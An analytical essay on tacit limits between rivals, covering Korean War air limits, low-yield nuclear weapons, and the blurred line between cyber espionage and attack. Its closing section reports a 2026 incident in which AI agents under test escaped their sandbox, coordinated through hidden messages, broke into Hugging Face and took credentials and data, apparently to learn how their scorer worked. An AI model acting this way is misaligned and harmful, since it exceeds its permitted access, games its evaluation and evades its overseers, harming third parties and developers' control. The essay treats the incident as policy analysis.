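Schelling argues that the two sides settled on these limits because they were the ones both could recognize. Three other explanations don't require any such understanding between the two sides.

The communist side may simply have lacked the means to do more. This is plausible for the first two years. In November 1951 the CIA (1951) saw signs that the communists meant to fly combat missions from airfields inside Korea, and the following March the CIA (1952) reported evidence that they still hoped to use aircraft over the front. They may have been short of usable airfields rather than reluctant. This explanation is weaker for 1953. In *The Commander in Chief, Far East (Clark) to the Joint Chiefs*, General Mark Clark (1953) counted about 1,400 fighters and bombers that could reach UN bases or easily move within range, and wrote that the enemy had "a broad air capability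 which he has not yet exploited." Clark was asking for authority to bomb Manchuria, so he had a reason to exaggerate the threat, but he would have had to exaggerate greatly to turn a weak air force into one that size.

Shortage played some part on the American side too. During the war, *Planes*, the Aircraft Industries Association's trade journal, said the United States was sparing targets beyond the Yalu partly to avoid using up its strategic air power. Even so, the United States could certainly have bombed Manchuria.

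Fear of a wider war appears in nearly every American document on the subject, and it was tied to a threat. In a letter of May 1, 1951, preserved in British files as *Text of Personal Message of 1st May*, Acheson told the British foreign secretary that a major air attack from Chinese territory might make it "imperative" to strike the bases it came from. Fear explains why each side wanted to stop somewhere, but not why American bombers stopped at the river instead of five miles short of it.

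Pressure from allies does explain one decision, because senior American officials wanted hot pursuit and gave it up when their allies refused. But in the same letter Acheson insisted that the United States must be free to strike Chinese bases without first consulting its allies, and the limit lasted another two years. Allied pressure on Washington also can't explain communist restraint toward Japan and Pusan.

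The best evidence for Schelling is that the Yalu border remained the limit while the alternatives near it failed. The five-mile margin lasted less than a day, the zone for pursuit never came into force, and nobody created the demilitarized area that British and French officials favored south of the river. However, each alternative failed for its own reasons, and nearly all the evidence comes from American files. Chinese and Soviet leaders may have thought they were keeping a bargain, or they may have made separate calculations that happened to produce the same pattern.

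### Lines with nothing physical behind them

The Korean War offers only modest evidence that two rivals can keep to a limit that rests on convention alone. The 38th parallel had no physical basis, and armies crossed it four times within a year. The rule against combat between Soviets and Americans depended only on nationality, and it survived only as a public fiction. The ban on bombing South Korea is the best example of such a limit holding, but for much of the war the communists may not have been able to bomb it on any significant scale.

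A line has to be easy to identify, but the Yalu shows that it need not be hard to cross. A well-established border or a yes-or-no category might be easy enough to identify without a river. No limit of degree in Korea met this requirement. The 12-mile margin around Soviet territory did last, but the Americans set it for themselves, and it could work without Soviet leaders recognizing it.

The breaches in Korea were also small enough for the limits to survive them. Strafing an airfield gave the United States no lasting advantage, so an apology and an offer of damages could more or less restore the previous situation. An apology could not undo a breach that gave one country a lasting lead in AI.

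## Did low-yield nuclear weapons blur the line between conventional and nuclear war?

The limit on nuclear weapons had the strongest physical basis of the limits that held in Korea. The Nagasaki bomb had the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT, more than a thousand times that of any conventional bomb. Within about 15 years, American designers had built nuclear weapons no more powerful than the largest conventional ones. If the firebreak had depended on explosive power, it would have disappeared then.

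### Yield alone leaves no gap

The US Army deployed its smallest nuclear weapon, the Davy Crockett, from 1961 to 1971. According to Brookings' *The Davy Crockett*, soldiers could fire it from a jeep at a target one or two miles away. The projectile weighed 76 pounds, and at its lowest setting it had the force of about 10 tons of TNT. The most powerful conventional bomb the United States has used in war, the GBU-43/B, has a force of about 11 tons.

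| Explosion | Approximate yield (tons of TNT) | Nuclear? |
|---|---|---|
| Davy Crockett, lowest setting | 10 | Yes |
| GBU-43/B bomb | 11 | No |
| Davy Crockett warhead, two tests in 1962 | 18 and 22 | Yes |
| North Korea's first nuclear test, 2006 | 500 | Yes |
| W76-2 submarine warhead | 5,000 | Yes |
| Hiroshima bomb | 15,000 | Yes |
| W88 submarine warhead | 455,000 | Yes |

At its lowest setting, the Davy Crockett nuclear weapon differs in yield from the GBU-43/B conventional bomb by about a tenth, while the W88 nuclear warhead is about 45,000 times as powerful as the Davy Crockett. Sorting these weapons by yield would group the Davy Crockett with the conventional bomb.

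Small nuclear weapons also resemble conventional ones in how their blast behaves. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon Initiatives*, a 2004 briefing for the US Congress, explains that a 500-kiloton explosion destroys almost everything on the surface over a large and predictable area. With a 500-pound conventional bomb, a hill or a building can block the blast, so the damage depends on exactly where the bomb lands. The same becomes true of nuclear weapons as their yield falls.

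Other differences do not shrink with yield in the same way. The GBU-43/B weighs about 280 times as much as the Davy Crockett projectile. A nuclear weapon can be so light because its energy comes from reactions in atomic nuclei, which also release radiation and leave radioactive debris. At very low yields, the radiation kills people farther away than the blast does. Investigators can also use the debris to identify even a small explosion as nuclear. In a Senate debate recorded in the American Institute of Physics's *Senate Deliberations on Administration’s Nuclear Weapons Initiatives* (2003), Joseph Biden cited the physicist Sidney Drell's estimate that a one-kiloton weapon exploding 40 feet underground would throw about a million cubic feet of radioactive material into the air.

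Low-yield nuclear weapons also differed politically from conventional ones. An American officer could order an artillery barrage, but in principle only the president could decide to fire a Davy Crockett. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson said that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon" and that using one would be a political decision of the highest order.

### From Eisenhower's bullet to Kissinger's reappraisal

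Ten years earlier, the US government had been trying to get rid of this distinction. In February 1953, President Eisenhower and his advisers discussed Kaesong, an area of Korea set aside for truce talks, where the communists were massing troops. Watts recounts that Eisenhower suggested considering tactical (battlefield) atomic weapons. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to break down the "false distinction" between atomic weapons and all others. By October, he was talking about the need to remove a "taboo".

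In March 1955, Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else." China was then threatening Quemoy, an island near its coast held by the government on Taiwan. In his Nobel lecture, Schelling suggests that Dulles may have seen the crisis as a chance to dispel the taboo on nuclear weapons, since a few short-range weapons could have hit an invasion force at sea without killing civilians, but China did not invade. Schelling read Eisenhower's remark more as exhortation than as policy. That seems right, because a government would hardly need to keep announcing that nuclear weapons were ordinary if people already thought so.

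Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, made the best-known academic case for limited nuclear war in his 1957 book *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*. That summer, a front-page New York Times story examined the idea that smaller weapons had made a "little" nuclear war less outlandish, according to the History News Network's *Henry Kissinger in the 1950s backed the use of tactical nukes*. Such a war would have needed a new line somewhere between battlefield nuclear weapons and the bombing of cities. *It's better to forget physics* (Ruhl, 2020) found that the theorists themselves called the category of tactical nuclear weapons "arbitrary" and "illogical", but thought the free world's survival depended on it.

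Kissinger published a reappraisal in 1960, and by 1961 he was arguing that the West should rely mainly on conventional forces in a limited war. One of his reasons was that American officers and their allies could not agree on what a limited nuclear war would look like. If allies who could meet whenever they liked had not agreed on the limits, enemies in the middle of a nuclear war were unlikely to settle on the same ones without talking. But once in office, Kissinger and President Nixon looked for limited nuclear options again, according to Burr's *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War*.

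### Should governments strengthen the line?

Brodie agreed in 1965 that the world was going to treat nuclear weapons as different, but he did not want Washington to make that a rigid rule. He thought the firebreak's advocates were confusing the claim that nuclear weapons are so terrible that nobody should use them with the claim that any use would set off uncontrolled escalation. He pointed out that evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second, and might even count against it. If people fear and abhor a weapon, they are less likely to fire it automatically, even after an enemy has used one.

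He therefore thought that using a few nuclear weapons, or threatening to, was at least as likely to stop a war from growing as to expand it. The effect would depend on what the enemy wanted. If Soviet leaders had got into a fight over Berlin by mistake and were anxious to get out, a firm response might make them retreat sooner.

Brodie also thought the firebreak had drawbacks. China entered the Korean War after watching American troops fight for five months, sometimes desperately, without using nuclear weapons. In 1965, when China was threatening to intervene in Vietnam, Brodie was struck by how completely both sides had left nuclear weapons out of the discussion. He allowed that the firebreak might be worth its drawbacks, but he wanted people to recognize them.

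If the line between conventional and nuclear weapons was too rigid, governments might have drawn one between small and large nuclear weapons. Brodie reported the usual objection that an enemy could misjudge the size of a bomb, or pretend to, and reply with a bigger one. He complained that people who raised it never asked whether the enemy would want to escalate. His complaint is fair, but misjudgment would still be a problem, because a commander under attack would have to measure an explosion to know whether it broke a rule about size. He could usually tell much more easily whether it was nuclear.

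Schelling accepted that the physical case for the distinction was weak for the smallest weapons. He asked what could be so awful about a nuclear bomb no larger than the biggest bombs of the Second World War, and reported two common answers. Some people felt that nuclear weapons were different, and thought that anyone who had to ask would not understand. Others argued that once armies had used any nuclear weapons, there would be no natural place to stop. Schelling thought the line was a convention, and that unwritten conventions could be harder to destroy than written ones because they exist in people's minds rather than on paper.

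Schelling's best evidence comes from Soviet spending. Brodie had relied on Soviet military writers, who rejected the idea of a firebreak, and throughout the 1960s the official Soviet position was that a war in Europe could not stay non-nuclear. But the Soviet Union was spending heavily on non-nuclear forces there, including aircraft that could carry conventional bombs. These forces would have been useless if every war was bound to become nuclear. Schelling called both alliances' spending on the ability to fight without nuclear weapons an unacknowledged form of arms control.

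The spending shows that Soviet planners thought a war could stay non-nuclear, but not that they were confident it would, since a cautious government would prepare for both conventional and nuclear war. Watts found no Soviet effort comparable to the American search for alternatives to general nuclear war.

Schelling also described people applying the line to peaceful nuclear explosions. In the 1970s, some engineers suggested generating electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. American arms controllers and energy analysts unanimously dismissed the idea, often without argument. As far as Schelling could tell, they wanted all nuclear explosions to remain unacceptable, including useful ones. This suggests that they objected to nuclear explosions as a category, regardless of how much harm a particular one would do.

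People can still deliberately weaken a convention. In 1954, Dulles and Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed using atomic bombs to save a besieged French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in Vietnam. Schelling cites the historian McGeorge Bundy's suggestion that they also hoped to make the use of such bombs internationally acceptable. If the bombs had saved the garrison and done little other damage, Johnson could not have said ten years later that nuclear weapons had gone unused for 19 years. Scholars also attribute the long record of non-use to fear of retaliation, moral revulsion, the lack of suitable targets and luck, and the effects of these are hard to separate from that of the convention.

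### The neutron bomb

Opponents of small nuclear weapons have often said that such weapons would "blur" the line between conventional and nuclear war. This can mean that people might be unable to tell whether a weapon was nuclear, or that leaders might be more willing to use a weapon that everyone knew was nuclear. Most of the public argument has been about the second worry.

One example is the neutron bomb, a small thermonuclear weapon designed to release more of its energy as neutrons, which can kill people at distances where the blast and heat are fairly moderate. Officials and strategists argued about it in the early 1960s and again under President Carter in the late 1970s. According to Schelling, opponents in both periods feared that its low yield and supposedly "benign" way of killing would tempt leaders to use it where they would not use other nuclear weapons, and that this first use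 would make the next one easier.

In the repeated game described earlier, a weapon that does less unwanted damage makes breaking the limit more tempting. A breach is no harder to recognize, although a rival might respond less firmly to a small one.

Fear of blurring the line between conventional and nuclear war may have helped keep the neutron bomb out of Europe, but it did not stop governments from building it. President Carter put off production in 1978. President Reagan ordered it in 1981, but kept the warheads in the United States. China also developed a neutron bomb in the 1980s, succeeding on its fifth attempt, according to Watts.

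### The five-kiloton limit

The US Air Force struggled to destroy Iraqi bunkers in the 1991 Gulf War, and American weapons laboratories then began studying very small nuclear warheads for such targets. The House Armed Services Committee objected in 1993 that these warheads "threaten to blur the distinction between conventional and nuclear conflict". It also worried about their effect on talks to ban nuclear tests and stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and doubted they would be much use now that conventional weapons were so accurate.

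Congress then passed the Spratt-Furse provision, which banned research and development that could lead to the production of a new nuclear weapon of less than five kilotons. Its sponsors were using a limit on yield, which varies by degree, to protect the yes-or-no distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. The Congressional Research Service reported that the five-kiloton threshold had only slight relevance for the military or the weapons laboratories. A former associate director of one laboratory said that most designs that would greatly reduce unintended damage had yields above five kilotons, so the ban did not cover them.

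The ban was also hard to interpret. It allowed safety work on existing weapons and studies of what other countries might build. When officials at the Department of Energy asked their lawyers in 1999 what was legal, the lawyers said it depended heavily on the facts. The department was not even sure that it could help the Pentagon study ways of attacking buried targets, and Congress had to pass another provision in 2000 to say that it could. Two rival governments would have found such a dispute much harder to settle than officials within one government, who could read the same law and ask the legislators what they meant.

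In 2003, the Bush administration asked Congress to repeal the ban, arguing that its wording had a "chilling effect" because almost any research might conceivably lead to a weapon. Senator Dianne Feinstein replied that weapons under five kilotons would begin to blur the line and be easier to use. Senator Edward Kennedy said that "a nuke is a nuke is a nuke." Both senators opposed repeal, but Kennedy's remark suggests that the line was clear. Their positions are consistent only if the danger was that leaders would become more willing to cross it.

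Supporters of the research wanted a weapon that could destroy deeply buried targets. Senator Lindsey Graham asked what the United States should do if Osama bin Laden was in a mountain fortress and close to finishing a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Biden answered that a warhead could not get more than about 50 feet into dry rock before breaking up, so destroying a deeply buried target would take a large weapon, not a low-yield one.

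The Senate voted 53 to 41 to reject Feinstein's attempt to block funding for the administration's plans, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Fund Administration's Nuclear Weapons Initiatives* (2003). Congress repealed the Spratt-Furse ban the same year, but stated that the repeal did not authorize testing, acquiring or deploying a low-yield weapon, and required specific approval before engineering work could begin. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Approves Research on New Nuclear Weapons* reports that the head of the government's nuclear weapons agency had denied that the military needed a new weapon. The United States did not produce a new low-yield warhead, as opponents of the repeal had feared it would, until more than 15 years later.

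### The W76-2

That warhead was the W76-2, which American submarines carry on their Trident missiles. Engineers made it by modifying an existing 90-kiloton warhead so that only its first stage would explode. The Federation of American Scientists' *US Deploys New Low-Yield Nuclear Submarine Warhead* puts its yield at about five kilotons and estimates that the government made about 50. The first submarine to carry it left port in late 2019.

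The Trump administration argued in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that Russia might use a small nuclear weapon if it was losing a conventional war. Russian leaders, in this view, might expect an American president to do nothing, because the only weapons certain to get through Russian air defenses were far larger. The administration said a small warhead on a missile would correct that impression and so raise the threshold for nuclear use. Critics said it would lower the threshold by giving the president a weapon that was easier to use. They also pointed out that the United States already had about 1,000 weapons with low-yield settings, although aircraft had to deliver them.

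Neither side has much evidence about how leaders would behave. The Congressional Research Service's *A Low-Yield, Submarine-Launched Nuclear Warhead* (2021) notes that some supporters argued the United States had kept low-yield weapons throughout the Cold War without becoming more likely to use them. The Federation of American Scientists found no firm evidence that Russian decisions depended on the yield of American weapons. If both claims are right, the W76-2 was less dangerous than its critics feared and less useful than its supporters hoped.

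The most concrete objection was that a Russian radar operator who saw a Trident missile coming could not tell whether it carried one five-kiloton warhead or several 455-kiloton ones. Defenders of the W76-2 replied that Russia could at least distinguish a single missile from a massive attack, and would probably wait until it had done so. They added that Britain had put low-yield warheads on the same type of missile for years without anyone complaining of confusion. Even so, a firebreak based on size still had its old problem, which is that a government might have to decide how to respond before the warhead exploded and its yield could be known.

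### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Russia revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024 to allow nuclear use in response to a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territorial integrity. The 2020 version had required a threat to the existence of the state. The revision widens the circumstances in which Russia says it might use nuclear weapons, but the published text has no separate rule for small ones. This is some evidence against the view, cited earlier from an opinion essay, that Russian doctrine does not necessarily treat the use of a short-range nuclear weapon as crossing the firebreak. Russian commanders may, however, plan to act differently from the published doctrine.

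The United States has kept the W76-2 and has been developing a nuclear cruise missile for ships and submarines. These decisions have revived the same argument about deterrence and the risk of war. In October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. The distinction between explosive and non-explosive tests was clear enough to reassure people, but outsiders may be unable to verify it when the yield is very small and the test is underground.

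The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, counted a five-kiloton W76-2 and a 455-kiloton W88 as one warhead each, so even its numerical limits depended first on whether a weapon was nuclear.

### How strong is the firebreak?

Watts concluded in 2013 that there were many firebreaks rather than one, because each depended on the leaders and the war involved. He thought the taboo against using nuclear weapons was weakening, and that someone was increasingly likely to use one within 10 or 20 years. He was most worried about Russia and Pakistan, which seemed to see a use for a few low-yield weapons in a conventional war they were losing. He thought North Korea's threshold might still be high, since using a nuclear weapon would almost certainly destroy the regime.

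Watts based this mostly on doctrine, weapons programs and his reading of what leaders wanted, and he acknowledged that some of the motives he described were speculative. Events since then have been less grim than he forecast. Ukrainian troops held part of Russia's Kursk region for months from August 2024, and India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and aircraft for four days in May 2025. None of the nuclear powers involved used a nuclear weapon. But the 20 years are not over, and neither Russia nor Pakistan was close to the kind of defeat Watts had in mind.

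A firebreak that is narrow in Watts's sense can still be clear, but two of his observations about China raise doubts about how clear the nuclear one is. China's missile force kept nuclear and conventional missiles together, so an enemy might not know which kind was coming. Chinese military writers had also discussed using a nuclear weapon to produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that disables electronics, as part of a high-tech local war in which nuclear weapons "may walk out of deterrence". A pulse weapon exploding high above the earth might kill nobody directly, and it would serve much the same purpose as jamming or a cyberattack. Someone who classified weapons by what they do might not put it with the Hiroshima bomb. The pulse weapon is probably a better example of blurring than the Davy Crockett, which killed in ways that nobody would have confused with ordinary shellfire.

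War games offer a little evidence about what would happen after a small nuclear strike. In his 2020 book *The Bomb*, the journalist Fred Kaplan describes one that senior officials in the Obama administration played twice. In the scenario, Russia was fighting NATO in the Baltic region and fired a low-yield nuclear weapon. A group of deputies chose to respond with conventional forces. Their bosses chose a nuclear strike on Belarus, which had taken no part in the attack. One scenario played twice cannot prove much, but both groups readily recognized that Russia had crossed the line between conventional and nuclear war. They disagreed about how to respond, and the possibility of such disagreement might give an attacker some hope of getting away with using a small weapon.

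### A test that did not depend on yield

The line between nuclear and conventional weapons survived even though the two overlapped in size. The Davy Crockett had about the same force as a large conventional bomb, but everyone could still agree that it was nuclear. Its use of a nuclear reaction made it so, and would have whether its yield was ten tons or ten million. This suggests that a line in AI could survive smooth progress in capability, but only if AI has a similar feature that people can identify at any level of capability.

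A capability score is more like yield. If one AI model solves 60 problems out of 100 and another solves 61, the extra problem may be the only difference between them. A rule that applied only to models scoring above 60 would resemble the five-kiloton limit of 1993 more than the firebreak. Governments would have to argue about how to measure the score and which research was likely to raise it, and rivals would have no particular reason to settle on 60.

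An army also knew whether a shell was nuclear before firing it, so its government could forbid the shot without calculating the damage. For a line in AI to work the same way, a developer would need to know which side of it a system or action was on before going ahead, and a rival would need to reach the same answer.

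## Why has no line settled between cyber espionage and cyber attack?

Cyber espionage means stealing information through a computer network, while a cyber attack means using one to disrupt or damage something. The two are plainly different, but the difference shows only at the end of an operation, which makes it less useful as a natural firebreak. A hacker who breaks into a power company's network may not yet know whether the break-in will lead to espionage or an attack.

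### Why the two begin alike

*The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan's 2017 book on hacking between states, gives the fullest explanation. A government that wants to be able to switch off a rival's radar or power grid in a war usually has to get into the network before the war starts. It has to learn how the equipment works and stay hidden so that the rival doesn't throw it out, and a spy needs the same hidden access.

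Buchanan argues that defenders want access to their adversaries' computers too, because one way to stop hackers is to break in and see what they are planning. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* gives an example from the documents Edward Snowden leaked. The US National Security Agency (NSA) got into computers that Chinese hackers were using and learned about their past victims, future targets and tools. Buchanan thinks a government that discovers such an intrusion is unlikely to see it as defensive.

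Access to a network does not show whether an intruder intends to spy or attack, and the intruder may change plans once inside. *Ben Buchanan, The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, a review for the Modern War Institute, makes this point about states, whose intentions can change overnight. Even a truthful promise that an intrusion was only for spying would therefore offer little reassurance in a crisis. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines the danger that, in a confrontation between the United States and China, one side could mistake the other's intelligence gathering for preparation to attack.

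### SolarWinds and Volt Typhoon

In 2020, Russian hackers hid code in a routine update to network management software from the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers received the update, and the hackers used it to get deeper into the networks of about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. They read emails and took documents but, as far as anyone has found, did not break anything, so most analysts called the operation espionage.

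Not everyone treated the SolarWinds hack as espionage at first. Senator Dick Durbin called it virtually a declaration of war. When the White House blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021, it said the hack had given the service the ability to spy on or potentially disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems. The United States responded with sanctions, and there was little public pressure to do more. *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, published in The National Interest, describes a survey in which only 48 percent of Americans had seen "some" or "a lot" of news about the hack.

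According to TSA's *U.S. and International Partners Publish Cybersecurity Advisory* (2024), US agencies said in February 2024 that their evidence on Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state hackers, strongly suggested that China was preparing for destructive attacks in a major crisis or conflict. They described a shift from espionage to "pre-positioning", which means getting into a system now to be able to disrupt it later.

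As with SolarWinds, the evidence of the hackers' purpose came from their targets and from what they did once inside. A water company's pumps hold few secrets compared with a government department's email, so it is reasonable to infer that hackers who target them intend sabotage rather than spying. That inference would be much weaker for a port or a telephone network, which could interest both a spy and a saboteur.

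China denies involvement in the Volt Typhoon intrusions. However, Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese officials at a secret meeting linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. Their remarks were indirect, but most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission. If the Americans were right, China may have meant the intrusions as a warning.

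Even the extent of the Volt Typhoon intrusions is disputed. HSToday's *Volt Typhoon Was 'Not Successful' at Persisting in Critical Infrastructure, NSA Says* reports the NSA's view that the campaign failed to keep its access. But in The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, Rob Lee, who runs the security company Dragos, says the hackers remain very active and some compromised sites are ones "we will never find."

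### The lines that people tried to draw

A group of international lawyers wrote the Tallinn Manual at the invitation of NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia and published the first edition in 2013. The manual sorts cyber operations by their effects and defines an attack as one that can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. The 2017 edition adds that peacetime espionage does not in itself break international law, although the methods a state uses might.

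This test works well for a generator that catches fire. It gives little guidance on hidden access that has had no effects yet, and it is hard to apply to an operation that freezes a country's banks without breaking anything. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, report a general consensus that only an operation with physical effects gives the victim a right of self-defense. They add that this may be changing, since the updated manual suggests that severe disruption of infrastructure could count. France said in 2019 that it did not rule out treating an operation without physical effects as a use of force. Unlike physical damage, which is close to a yes-or-no matter, "severe" disruption is a matter of degree.

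Governments tried a different line at the United Nations. In 2015, a group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on voluntary peacetime norms. One was that states should not intentionally damage each other's critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. On December 23 of that year, the General Assembly called on its members to follow the group's report. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

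UN members have repeatedly reaffirmed the norm, but its wording doesn't cover hackers who get into a water plant and wait, because they have not damaged anything. *Cyber Redlines and China* (Vish, 2026) suggests closing this gap with an American red line against access to systems that have no espionage value and are useful to an intruder only for harming civilians. Intruders would break the rule just by being in such a system, whatever they intended.

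This proposal is clever because it draws the line by where an intruder goes instead of why. The Yalu River was a similar line in the Korean War, so an American pilot did not have to guess what Chinese leaders would think of his motives. But China could see bombs landing beyond the Yalu, whereas the United States may never find some of the intruders in its utilities.

The rule would presumably have to bind Washington too. In 2019, The New York Times reported that the United States had placed potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid, which President Trump denied. In May 2026, after meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing, Trump said of China, "We spy like hell on them too," according to Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that he also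 said Xi brought up American attacks in China.

Presidents Obama and Xi drew a narrower line in September 2015. Each promised that his government would not conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. A spy could still steal the design of a jet engine to learn about a rival's air force, but not to help a manufacturer at home, even though the break-in and the stolen file might be identical. American officials said that their own spies did not steal for companies. By that account, China had to change more than the United States did to keep the promise.

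In June 2016, the security company FireEye reported a large drop in Chinese break-ins. The drop had begun in 2014, before the two presidents met, and FireEye also pointed to China's military reforms and to American indictments and threats of sanctions. In December 2018, US prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers over a long campaign of theft from technology companies, and American officials said China had broken its promise. The understanding may have reduced commercial theft for a while, but the timing makes it hard to say by how much.

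### Do people see cyber attacks as different in kind?

The Tallinn Manual treats equal harm the same way whether a computer or a bomb causes it. In a 2019 study whose title begins "Escalation firebreaks", the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether the American public does too.

Researchers recruited almost 1,100 US citizens through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market. Each person read about an attack on American infrastructure and said what retaliation they would support. Schneider's (2018) slides describe nine versions of an attack on a power plant. The attack was cyber, conventional or nuclear, and it caused economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout. This let the researchers compare responses to different weapons that did the same harm.

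When the attack killed thousands of Americans, support for retaliatory air strikes was as follows.

| Means of attack | Support for air strikes |
|---|---|
| Cyber | 42% |
| Conventional | 55% |
| Nuclear | 62% |

The drop from conventional to cyber is 13 percentage points, almost twice the seven-point difference between conventional and nuclear. But with about 120 people in each version, chance could easily produce a seven-point difference even if the groups were equal. A 13-point difference is only just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

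Kreps and Schneider offered several possible reasons for the difference. People may have been unable to imagine a cyber attack that killed thousands, since none had. They may have doubted that anyone could identify the attacker, or found an attack without bombs less frightening. Hedgecock and Sukin note in *Responding to Uncertainty* that the reason remained unclear, and their experiment suggests that covertness matters more than an attack's means or effects. If so, some of the apparent difference between cyber and conventional attacks is a difference between hidden and open ones. The Soviet pilots in Korea, who used ordinary guns but hid their nationality, fit this explanation.

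Later experiments also found that people care what kind of weapon is used. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans supported answering a cyber attack in kind. Allison and colleagues asked 1,046 American adults about strikes by their own side. Expected civilian casualties mattered most, but when casualties and effectiveness were equal, people preferred cyber attacks to conventional strikes and liked nuclear weapons least.

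So there may be something like a firebreak between cyber and conventional attacks, at least in American public opinion, though 42 percent is still a lot of support for air strikes. This is a different line from the one between espionage and cyber attack, which these experiments did not test. It could also be dangerous, because a government that expects a weaker response to deaths from a cyber attack has less reason to avoid causing them.

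### Agreed competition or low stakes?

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett are more optimistic about how rivals behave. In a May 2018 paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, cited in the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019), they argued that states had settled into an "agreed competition", in which they hack each other all the time but tacitly keep the effects below those of an armed attack. If so, states don't need a line between espionage and minor sabotage, because the line that matters is the threshold of armed attack. Lawfare's *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence* discusses their claim that only two observable cyber operations had been escalatory.

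The record does show restraint. The Cato Institute's *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* examined cyber operations from 2000 to 2016 and found that few were aggressive attacks aimed at a decisive result, and that attacks neither provoked nor deterred further attacks. This second finding weakens the case for a tacit bargain, which normally depends on each side expecting a breach to bring a response.

The restraint might instead reflect how little was at stake. Cyber operations usually do less physical damage than bombs, and War on the Rocks points out that this can make them easier to tolerate as well as easier to use. A government has little reason to start a war over some lost files or a website that went down for a day.

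Operations that went past the supposed line can help us choose between these explanations. Stuxnet, malicious software that was probably an American and Israeli project, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran did not respond with armed force. In 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread from Ukraine around the world and did about $10 billion of damage. Western governments responded mainly with public blame, sanctions and criminal charges, much as they did to SolarWinds. If the line were at effects comparable to an armed attack, we would expect responses to change more sharply when an operation reached it. These cases fit the low-stakes explanation better, though they also fit the idea that governments see any cyber operation as milder than force.

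Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that cyber operations have acted as a pressure-release valve in the relative peace since 1991 by giving leaders nonlethal options, but may escalate conflicts in other conditions. Two events in 2019 show how much outcomes can vary. After Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes and the United States carried out a cyber operation. A month earlier, during fighting in Gaza, Israel had bombed a building that it said Hamas hackers were using.

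Neither case involved two great powers on the verge of war. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* warns that nobody has seen cyber operations in a military crisis between nuclear-armed peers, and finds no research that supports expecting them to calm such a crisis. Low stakes probably explain most of the restraint so far. A tacit line might also exist, but the evidence comes almost entirely from periods when neither side had much reason to cross it.

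### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI models that can take actions on computers) broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit weaknesses in software, with reduced safeguards. It had tried to isolate the test environment from the internet, but the agents got out. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes such behavior as "dangerous actions that no human directed."

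The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. It did not, so they gained nothing from the attack.

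Hugging Face could not see any of this reasoning. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of July 16, the company wrote that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion and that it did not know which model was behind it. It had reported the matter to law enforcement. Cameron writes in *The five-day gap* that the company believed it was under criminal attack until OpenAI came forward on July 21. But the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka reports that a cofounder said the company had suspected a leading AI lab and did not think the intent was malicious. Even if the company had guessed correctly, it would still have had to respond as if the guess might be wrong.

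The agents took credentials and some private data, as a spy might. They also gained enough control over some servers to have done serious damage, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. The intrusion's effects were closer to those of espionage than of an attack, but its purpose fit neither category, since no government or competitor wanted the information and nobody was preparing to sabotage the company. Such intrusions are also hard to classify in law. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that the victim's duties to report a breach are unchanged, but that it is less clear how computer misuse offences apply or who is responsible for an agent's acts.

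If the agents had broken into a Chinese telephone company instead, Beijing might have asked Washington whether the United States was responsible. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until July 20, more than a week after it began. During a similar delay, American officials could have honestly denied knowing about an operation that came from an American company. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* writes that Beijing already worries about American firms developing powerful cyber technologies that leave Chinese networks exposed.

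The United States could apologize after American pilots strafed a Soviet airfield in 1950 because it knew what the pilots had done. A channel for the United States and China to discuss incidents might help with accidents involving AI agents, but only after someone had identified whose agents they were.

### When one capability serves many purposes

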